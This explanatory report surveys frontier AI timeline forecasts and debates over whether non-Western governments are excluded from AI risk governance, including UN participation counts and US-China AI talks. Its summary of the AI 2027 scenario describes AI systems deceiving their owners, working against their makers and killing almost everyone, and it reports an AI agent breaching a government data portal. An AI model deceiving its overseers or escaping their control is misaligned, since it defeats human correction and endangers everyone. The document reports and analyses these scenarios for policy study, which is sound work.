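# Uneven global attention to frontier AI forecasts and the place of non-Western governments in AI risk debates

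## Frontier AI forecasts and the governments that discuss them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A frontier AI forecast is a dated or probabilistic claim about when such systems will reach a stated ability, or what will follow once they do. Many of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently. Some also concern loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct them. People in North America and Europe write, fund and debate most of this work. Most governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East have had little part in it, and commentators disagree about why and whether it matters.

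### Three kinds of forecast

A scenario describes one possible future as a story, often month by month. An expert survey asks many researchers the same questions and pools their answers. A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly to track how their views change.

The scenario that officials and journalists are most likely to have come across is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project. The project is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people in every field, follows by the end of that year. The team chose this as its single most likely path, but its median dates were later because a market crash or a war over Taiwan could slow AI progress, even if neither was likely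 on its own.

The AI Futures Project now publishes its forecasters' medians separately. The milestone it follows most closely is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August 2026 the project reported slightly shorter timelines again. It also clarified that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, which earlier updates had left vague.

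One method behind these dates uses *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo puts *u* at about 2 today, assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and expects the automated coder when *u* reaches about 20. For *u* − 1 to go from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or some 21 months, which from August 2026 means the spring of 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for *u* today, based on a study by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. Starting from there takes nearly nine doublings and moves the date to 2030.

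AI Impacts, a research group, runs the main expert survey, questioning thousands of AI researchers about two events. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point at which machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone does it. Assuming science continues without disruption, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey.

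The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the newest results from a standing panel. The panel combines AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry with "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Under the institute's strict definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists estimate when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

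| Source | Event | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo); mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 (experts); 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

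The top of the last column and its latest date are nearly ninety years apart, but much of that gap comes from differences between the events being forecast, not between the forecasters. A company could dismiss its programmers years before any system met the institute's test for AGI. Wording also has a large effect. The answers to the two AI Impacts questions are 69 years apart, even though the questions look nearly equivalent, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 from a separate group of forecasters for "human-level machine intelligence". That phrase sounds like the AI Impacts term but covers only cognitive tasks and has no condition about cost.

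The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if it does. The date by which the event has an even chance of happening is therefore somewhat later. The range is also wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition. A finance ministry planning for 2035 could use these forecasts to justify either urgency or patience, depending on which figure it used.

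### What *AI 2027* describes, and who finds out

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its AI research, keeps the best ones in-house and pulls further ahead. In January 2027, only about 200 of its staff, some 50 US officials and a number of Chinese spies know the full abilities of its newest model, which the spies steal a month later.

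By May the US President has seen an even better system, but America's allies, including Britain and the European Union, have not been told about it. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks) before deploying them, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment. In August the US government gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) some useful information and limited access. By then American companies hold 70% of the world's AI computing power and China holds 10%, leaving about 20% for everyone else.

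In the scenario, a memo leaked in October gives evidence that OpenBrain's latest AI system is working against its makers. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but a joint committee of OpenBrain and the US government makes the decision. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the rest of the world watches the American and Chinese arms buildup "in horror" with no means of stopping it. Both countries' AI systems deceive their owners, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and ends up in charge of a superintelligence that obeys it and strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart.

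The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is fiction, and it is evidence of how one group of American forecasters pictures the world rather than of how governments will behave. Within weeks of publication, the team had to answer several criticisms. Max Harms doubted that China would clearly fall behind, or would "wake up" to a need to catch up. Steve Newman argued that a single bottleneck anywhere in AI research would spoil the predicted acceleration. In its August 2026 review, the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It said its prediction that Beijing would by then have merged China's AI projects into one was probably wrong, but added that its members are not experts on China.

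Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario. 80,000 Hours repeated the claim about Vance in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an August 2026 interview with Kokotajlo. Some governments also write their own scenarios. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) succeeds a set that the office first developed in 2023 to help policymakers plan, and it carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy.

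In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the world delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would slow research, make AI companies more open about what they are building, and spread power across more companies and countries. The world's governments would negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, and a "Citizen's Dividend" would give the average person a share of the growth that follows.

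Other countries get more from *Plan A* than they did from *AI 2027*, but the plan's delay depends on decisive action by the US and Chinese governments. Semafor described the plan as a call for those two to cooperate on a temporary pause. One of the main questions in the dispute over who belongs in these debates is whether other governments would help write such an arrangement or would receive its benefits on terms set in Washington and Beijing.

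### Why "non-Western" does not mean "excluded"

Writers use several terms to group governments in these debates, all of them imprecise. Developer states are those whose companies build frontier AI, chiefly the United States and China. The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, though writers disagree about whether it includes China. Some prefer "Global Majority" for roughly the same countries, because it stresses that most people live there and that their peoples share a history of marginalisation.

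China is a non-Western country and a major developer of frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though it cost roughly 80% less to run. The research group Forethought treats China as the only other supplier for countries that cannot get American frontier AI.

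Japan, a member of the G7 group of rich democracies, led the group's work on rules for advanced AI in 2023. Singapore has its own AI safety institute. India hosted the international AI summit of February 2026. The United Arab Emirates trains its own models and is building a very large data-centre campus with American partners. Singapore and the Emirates also belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations, although both are richer per person than most of Europe.

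*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* uses "bridge powers" to mean mid-sized economies outside the United States and China that have real AI resources. It proposes that they pool their computing power, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries outside the United States and China. A country with neither researchers nor computing power to pool is in a very different position, whether or not it is considered Western. Western governments can also be left out, as Britain and the European Union are for most of *AI 2027*.

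### Being in the room, and what it is worth

The word "excluded" also needs care, because governments can take part in a discussion to very different degrees. Suppose companies seldom test their AI systems in the languages spoken in a certain country, and that country sends a minister to a summit. She attends and signs the closing declaration, so her government has presence. If she can get testing in those languages onto the agenda, it has voice. If companies then agree to run such tests before they release a model, and would not have done so otherwise, it has influence.

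The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England shows the difference between presence and influence. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration, including the United States and China, so all of them had presence. Britain, the host, also set up a testing institute. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a personal newsletter that argues for more British investment in the field, tomsmilton writes that the institute was the only non-American government body to receive the American company Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Such access goes well beyond signing a declaration, but it would count as influence only if the institute's findings changed what the company did.

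Governments discuss AI risk in four kinds of forum. Rich-country clubs, such as the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, have few members. The summit series that began at Bletchley includes a wider group of governments, as well as AI companies. The United Nations gives every member state a seat. Governments also hold bilateral talks, especially the United States and China.

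There are four competing views of this uneven attention. Some hold that shutting most governments out is wrong, because people everywhere will live with what a few countries and companies decide. Others answer that only a few governments have any influence over frontier AI, so agreement among them is enough. Critics of the forecasts say that speculation about future systems draws attention and money away from harms that AI does now and from needs that are more pressing in most of the world. Others argue that poorer countries should take the forecasts seriously for their own sake, since they would have the least protection if even the slower forecasts came true.

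## The view that most governments are wrongly shut out

In September 2026 Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in shaping. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned at the UN that bad governance of AI could "leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, compared AI with climate change and said developing nations should have an equal voice on both. Reuters reported the speeches in *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), published by The Straits Times.

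Two longer works make the same case. In 2023, Guterres appointed a group of experts, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that most international efforts to govern AI leave out entire regions. Okolo and Raji (2026) extend the complaint to companies in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. They write that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Baidu set standards in practice, while the United States and the European Union lead on regulation.

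People who hold this view tend to combine two independent arguments. They say that the present arrangement is unfair to those it leaves out, and that rules made without most governments will not work.

### The argument from shared risk

The argument about fairness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who bear a serious risk from a decision have a right to a say in it.
2. Decisions about frontier AI put people everywhere at serious risk.
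3. A few governments and companies make those decisions.
4. So the present arrangement is unjust to everyone else.

Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI relies on it when it says that equity demands "meaningful roles" for more voices in governing a technology that affects everyone. Stated so broadly, the principle would give people a say in too many decisions. A rise in American interest rates can cause a recession in Mexico, yet few people think Mexicans should vote at the Federal Reserve. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only grave risks that those who bear them cannot avoid.

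Loss of control of a frontier AI system would pass that test. Belize can regulate hiring software sold there, but its laws could not protect its citizens from a system that escaped control in California. The second premise therefore depends on the forecasts, and the more seriously someone takes them, the stronger the claim of distant governments to a say in how frontier AI develops. Donald Trump, who told the UN that warnings about AI were vastly overblown and has called the risks a "hoax", rejects the premise.

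The ministers, though, were mostly talking about other risks. Briceño mentioned inequality, displaced workers and exposed critical systems, and Wagner feared a repeat of past economic imbalances. Those concerns would still apply if the forecasts turned out to be wrong. They also support a weaker conclusion, because a government can deal with some of them at home, through its own labour law or choice of suppliers, without any say over what OpenAI or Google builds next.

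Guterres's comparison with climate change gives the argument much of its appeal, since countries that emitted little carbon also suffer from warming. Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, doubts the parallel in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint* (2024), his response to a leaked draft of the UN report. He writes that climate scientists share a vast record of observations, whereas only a small group of experts has most of the information about AI. That is a good reason to expect worldwide rule-making on AI to go badly for now, but it does not weaken anyone's claim to a say. People who cannot see a risk for themselves arguably need a say more.

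The premises also leave open how large a say people should have. Guterres wants an equal voice for developing nations, while Okolo and Raji want regional working groups with real decision-making power. A government could accept the whole argument and still think a right to be consulted is enough.

### The argument from legitimacy

A rule is legitimate, as the term is used here, when the governments subject to it accept that its makers had the right to make it. According to the second argument, governments will not accept, and so will not follow, rules that others wrote without them.

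The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argues that AI governance must be global to prevent arms races, stop countries from competing by lowering their safety standards, and deal with incidents that cross borders. It says small groups of countries can defeat their own purposes by keeping others out of the meetings where governments set agendas and share information. If governments ever agree on red lines for AI, perhaps like the ban on human cloning, they can enforce them only if the whole world accepts them and somebody monitors compliance.

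The report also notes that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems get more expensive. Few countries could build a frontier system, so a limit on building one needs only those countries to cooperate. Many more will be able to run or copy last year's systems, so a rule about those systems needs almost every country to cooperate. This complicates the argument from legitimacy, which is strongest for AI some distance behind the frontier.

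The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) combines the two arguments and warns that procedural injustice will cause "legitimacy deficits". The Conference is based in Beijing, and its report favours a UN-centred system, as the Chinese government does. The report gives three causes of the imbalance. Powerful countries can dominate an agreement or withdraw from it. Rich countries set standards first, which raises compliance costs for later entrants. Developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence on decisions.

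Experience with European law counts against the prediction that governments excluded from writing AI rules will refuse to comply with them. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread to countries that had no vote on them. Draft AI laws in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico all take a risk-based approach, like the EU's AI Act.

Excluding governments may lead to bad rules rather than non-compliance. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji warn that copied laws may not suit local norms or enforcement capacity. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy gives some idea of what African governments would write for themselves. It covers environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' demand for water, and the erosion of indigenous knowledge. Living under a foreign rule that fits poorly is also a grievance in itself, so the Brussels effect supports the fairness argument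 for including these governments, although it weakens the argument that they won't comply if excluded.

### What the figure of 118 countries measures

Evidence for the third premise, that only a few have a say, comes largely from a count by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. It took seven initiatives from outside the UN that each involve more than one region, and recorded which of the 193 UN member states were party to each:

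- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, which brings together governments and experts (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
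- the ministerial declaration of the next summit, in Seoul (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. Another 118 were party to none and 21 to just one, with large differences between regions. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union did not by itself count as being a party.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
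|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The seven countries that took part in every initiative are the members of the G7. That figure means little, because one of the initiatives is a G7 statement, which no other country could have joined. The figure of 118 countries that took part in none is more meaningful, because joining any one of the seven initiatives would have taken a country off that list.

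The count depends on which initiatives it includes. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, nearly all of them European, and its inclusion probably explains why even the smallest countries of Western Europe have a score. The African Union's strategy did not add to African governments' scores, because the count left out purely regional initiatives. It also left out the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, 53 countries that by May 2024 had backed the G7's principles for AI developers. Kerry, who counts China as part of the Global South, lists 19 Global South countries that take part in existing efforts. Brunei, Laos and Thailand are probably on his list because of the Friends Group.

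The largest omission is the UN's own work. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. Kerry notes that every UN member state took part in adopting the UNESCO text, so adding it to the sample would have cut the 118 to roughly zero. The omission is defensible because a measure that counts every country can't be used to find gaps, but it limits what can be concluded from the figure. Most governments were outside the smaller groups in 2024 but had still taken part in international agreements on AI.

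The 118 also exclude many non-Western countries. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil are left out because they belong to the G20. So are five of the six African countries with a score, since Egypt follows the OECD principles, South Africa is in the G20, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed in Seoul. Eight Latin American countries have a score, and Okolo and Raji name eight that belong to the OECD or follow its principles. Belize is not one of the eight they name, so Briceño's complaint applies to his own country.

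The count also covers AI governance in general. The OECD and G20 principles are from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and only the G7 statement and the two summit declarations deal mainly with the most advanced AI. Membership has also changed since 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that the Global Partnership on AI called for more members from low- and middle-income countries and that Morocco decided to join.

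### Six countries out of forty

The World Internet Conference cites the 118 figure and adds that only six of 40 countries surveyed had signed all five key international declarations on AI safety. The six are Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. This count comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), by a team under Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also co-led the Conference's report.

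"Signed all five declarations" is a loose description. One of the five items is the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which countries attended rather than signed. Two others are texts on military AI from summits in 2023 and 2024. Only the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement appear in both this count and the UN's.

Some entries also look wrong. The index lists the 2024 military text as the only item Canada missed, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* names Canada among the 61 countries that signed it. Correcting that would raise the count from six to seven. There may be more errors, because the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) reports that 57 states agreed to the 2023 text, while the index lists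 only 11 of its 40 countries as having done so. Further corrections could not change the result much, because only eight of the 40 attended the meeting of the safety institutes.

The index gives less support than the UN count does to the view that rich countries are included and poor ones are shut out. Three of the top six countries are Asian. Fifteen of the 40 countries have none of the five items, and eight of those, not counting Russia, are European, including Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Most of the eight belong to the European Union, which signed at Bletchley in its own right. South Africa is the only African country in the survey, although Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

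### Whether the leaders were the natural ones

Kerry accepts the UN count but doesn't find it ominous. He argues that because AI has advanced furthest in the G7 countries, they have the most pressing need to act and the resources to do it. He also says that a small group of like-minded governments can move faster than a group of 193.

Being advanced in AI explains the American and British roles better than it explains the G7's. Zeng's index ranks China third for readiness on AI safety, ahead of five G7 members. A public database of computer science papers lists 9,521 publications on AI safety by Chinese researchers, 9,319 by Americans and 810 by Italians. If being advanced in AI decided who led, China would have been in the leading group instead of Italy. G7 members used a forum they had formed long before modern AI.

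Kerry and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also disagree less than they seem to. The UN report calls selectivity "understandable" at an early stage, while governments are still experimenting, and says that wider representation becomes more important as governance matures. They disagree about how long the early stage should last. In 2024, Kerry thought AI was far from ready for centralised governance. But governments that went first because the need was urgent don't gain a permanent right to decide, and the argument from shared risk gets stronger each year that the same few governments stay in charge.

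### Membership and voice

Both counts measure who joined, but some countries stay off a list by choice, so absence does not prove exclusion. For example, 96 countries sent representatives to the 2024 summit on military AI and 61 countries signed its text, but China attended without signing.

A country can also have a voice in an agreement without joining it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, but none of them had signed it as of July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji. Egypt, by contrast, follows the OECD principles without belonging to the OECD. Okolo and Raji dismiss signatures on finished texts and invitations to the sidelines of meetings as forms of inclusion. They want Global Majority countries to have "a significant role in the origination of these efforts".

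By that standard, the best evidence that some governments lack a voice is what the agendas neglect. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI says major initiatives have given little attention to subjects that matter greatly in some regions, including access to computing power, control of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war. Its survey also found that Western experts perceived AI risks differently from experts elsewhere. Getting more governments to sign the same texts would reduce the count of 118 non-signatories but might not change the agendas.

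Even governments that join every initiative gain little control over frontier AI. Italy was party to all seven, but none of them lets it stop an American company from training a new model. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Most of the G7 could say the same about building and testing. The countries that joined the most initiatives have not used them to prepare for the worst outcomes either. The *Global Index for AI Safety* found no government strategy for existential risks from AI in any of its 40 countries.

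### Whether governments speak for the people at risk

The argument from shared risk is about people rather than the states being counted. Well under half of the world's population lives in the 118 countries, because they exclude China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. An Indian farmer may have no more say over frontier AI than a Congolese one, even though India's government has signed several of the texts.

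Some governments also represent their own citizens poorly. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarises a comparison of 135 countries, which found that many lack the public accountability and transparency needed to protect human rights as AI spreads. Giving such a government a seat might benefit its security services more than the people they monitor. Kerry adds that member states drive the UN process, whereas the OECD has a good record of involving people from outside government.

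Defenders of the view can reply that a flawed representative is better than none. Only a government can sign a treaty on its people's behalf or decide whether to adopt a standard, and the governments now in charge do not answer to Congolese voters. Still, the objection is a good reason to want more than extra seats for ministers. Okolo and Raji would set up policy research centres at local universities, pay for researchers and civil society groups to attend negotiations, and build regional centres of expertise in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. Most of this work would fall to Global Majority governments. That suggests these governments are absent partly because they lack trained officials and travel money, which an invitation to a summit would not provide.

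## The view that a few governments are enough

The American government could order OpenAI to delay a new model, and the Chinese government could do the same to companies in China. The Congolese government could not order such a delay, even with all the trained officials and travel money it needed, and neither could most of the governments that already attend AI summits. Some people conclude that the states hosting frontier developers should agree among themselves on how to handle the gravest risks, such as loss of control or a war that AI systems start by mistake. They can believe this without thinking that other countries' interests count for less. In their view, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would protect everyone, and inviting more governments would make it harder to reach.

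### Why a small group might do better

In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a 2023 essay published by the research group GovAI, Adan gives three reasons why officials in rich countries prefer small forums. A few countries produce most of the cutting-edge AI that the world uses, so agreement among them could remove much of the risk. Small groups of similar countries reach agreement faster. Other countries can join later, as more than 130 did with a minimum tax rate that began in talks at the OECD and the G20. Adan thinks these reasons have merit, but thinks officials undervalue the case for inclusion.

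Secrecy is another argument for a small group. If some governments agreed not to train any AI system above a certain size, each would want to check the others' data centres but would worry that inspectors might learn how its own best models work. Two governments would have one such relationship to manage, while 20 would have 190. A shared inspectorate would reduce that number, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, but somebody would have to set it up first.

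A worldwide treaty might take too long to set up. The Council of Europe needed about two years to draft its AI convention, even though most of the governments involved were on good terms. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, a little over two years away. If he is right, a treaty that governments began negotiating now could arrive after the systems it was meant to control.

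Few people hold all these opinions together. Kerry defends small groups for their speed, but he means groups of like-minded democracies. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* relies on the United States and China to act in time, although it would also spread power across more countries. In government, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads on relations with China, comes closest to advocating this view. He wants the two countries to show that they can compete and still meet "the responsibilities of leadership".

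The arguments also support different groups. The G7 countries are similar enough to agree quickly, but the group leaves out China. The United States and China build most of the frontier systems, but they are rivals, and there is little reason to expect them to agree faster than twenty friendly governments would. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals as an example of swift international action, and every UN member has since joined it. Climate talks have been slow despite fairly clear scientific agreement. Chesterman sees no such agreement about AI, and even less willingness to act together. If he is right, limiting negotiations to two governments would remove only one of the obstacles.

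Chesterman also questions whether governments are the right parties to count. A few private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments still have power over those companies through markets, infrastructure and the supply of key inputs. But an American president who promised Beijing that no US company would train a certain kind of system would need a way to make the companies comply.

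### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China are an early test of the two-government approach. At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September 2026, setting up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits and agreeing to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both points. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The dialogue is therefore not limited to superintelligence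 as *AI 2027* uses the term.

On 10 November Bessent added a third item, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails".

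| Item | How it became public | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | What it should produce beyond an exchange of views |
| Channel for incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Start date, which incidents count, what each side shares |
| Exchanges on testing models | Bessent's prepared remarks, November | Bessent described an expectation, not a commitment |
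| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, November | No written text |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press briefing, November | Content, timing and how they would apply |

The September items are the best supported, but even a fact sheet is only one government's account of a meeting. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) is the source for the gaps noted in the incident channel entry. Seven weeks after the September summit, Bessent's remarks still did not make clear whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

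The military agreement has the weakest support relative to its importance. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The leaders did put their position on nuclear war in writing. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes a joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen, which says that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways, first as humans being involved in "any military decisions" and then as a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. The second version would allow an army to let AI choose targets within an operation that a general had launched.

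For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists told the American broadcaster VOA what a working channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share with each other, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

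Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) getting into computers in either country without permission. Such agents can affect other countries too. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and nothing in the September fact sheet would oblige Washington or Beijing to warn Canberra about a similar case. A channel between two governments might prevent a war between them but still leave everyone else to learn about accidents on their own.

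The talks also show a weakness in the argument about secrecy, because these two governments have the most to hide from each other. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent says American companies need to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rivals can exchange testing methods, since each can explain how it tests without showing the other a model. Checking a limit on training would require them to reveal much more. A third country that both sides trusted might be better placed to do that checking than either rival, which is a practical reason to involve more than two governments.

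VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If so, the two-government approach currently offers a hotline and some conversations, which are worth having but fall far short of the limits on development that *Plan A* proposes.

### Trump's objection to rules in general

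In his speech to the other APEC leaders on 19 November, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements that need careful management.

Trump does not fit the small-group view, although he rejects worldwide rules and negotiates with Xi. Supporters of that view want a few governments to write strict rules on the gravest risks. Trump's objection to "anything to control" AI would rule out a strict treaty with China as well as one at the UN. He has said he worries that regulation would hold back American companies and help China take the lead. That is a reason to avoid binding the United States at all, however few governments are involved.

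Yet he announced the joint guardrails the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and notes that he gave no details. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report, from the day of the APEC speech, in which Trump said that both leaders want regulations. Perhaps he objects only to rules that other countries would help make, or perhaps the guardrails will be too loose to control anything. Until a text appears, his position is best treated separately from the argument for a strict agreement between two governments.

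Xi, the other leader whose agreement is supposed to be enough, does not make that case in public either. In July 2026 he told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he has offered to help developing countries build their own abilities.

### What the foreign policy experts expected

The idea has more support as a prediction. Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, though only 237 people addressed every section.

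One question was about who would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework on AI if one emerged by 2035. The largest group of respondents, though not a majority, chose a US–China agreement. The other options included the European Union, a UN-led process, a coalition of Global South states, and the United States with its close partners.

This support is weaker than it first appears. The question in CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* begins with "if", and although respondents saw a US–China deal as the most likely route to common governance, most doubted that much of it would emerge at all. On a scale from 0 for completely fragmented rules to 100 for common rules with enforcement, more than 80% gave a score below 50, and the median was 29. More than half also expected a conflict between the two countries to fragment governance further, so that route depends on a relationship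 that could collapse.

The question was also about a *multilateral* framework. Respondents who chose the US–China option were predicting that a deal between the two countries would lead to a wider one, which fits Adan's point about rules spreading later. They did not necessarily think two governments would be enough. In their shorter article on the results, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call the prospect of a US–China agreement dim and say such an agreement would leave most of the world "on the sidelines".

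The respondents were largely American insiders. CFR emailed its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes that it runs, and says the sample does not represent any broader population. Of the 232 who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America. At most two people came from each of Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. A survey of officials in Nairobi or Brasília might have produced a different favourite, since people in Washington may expect the decisive agreement to involve the United States.

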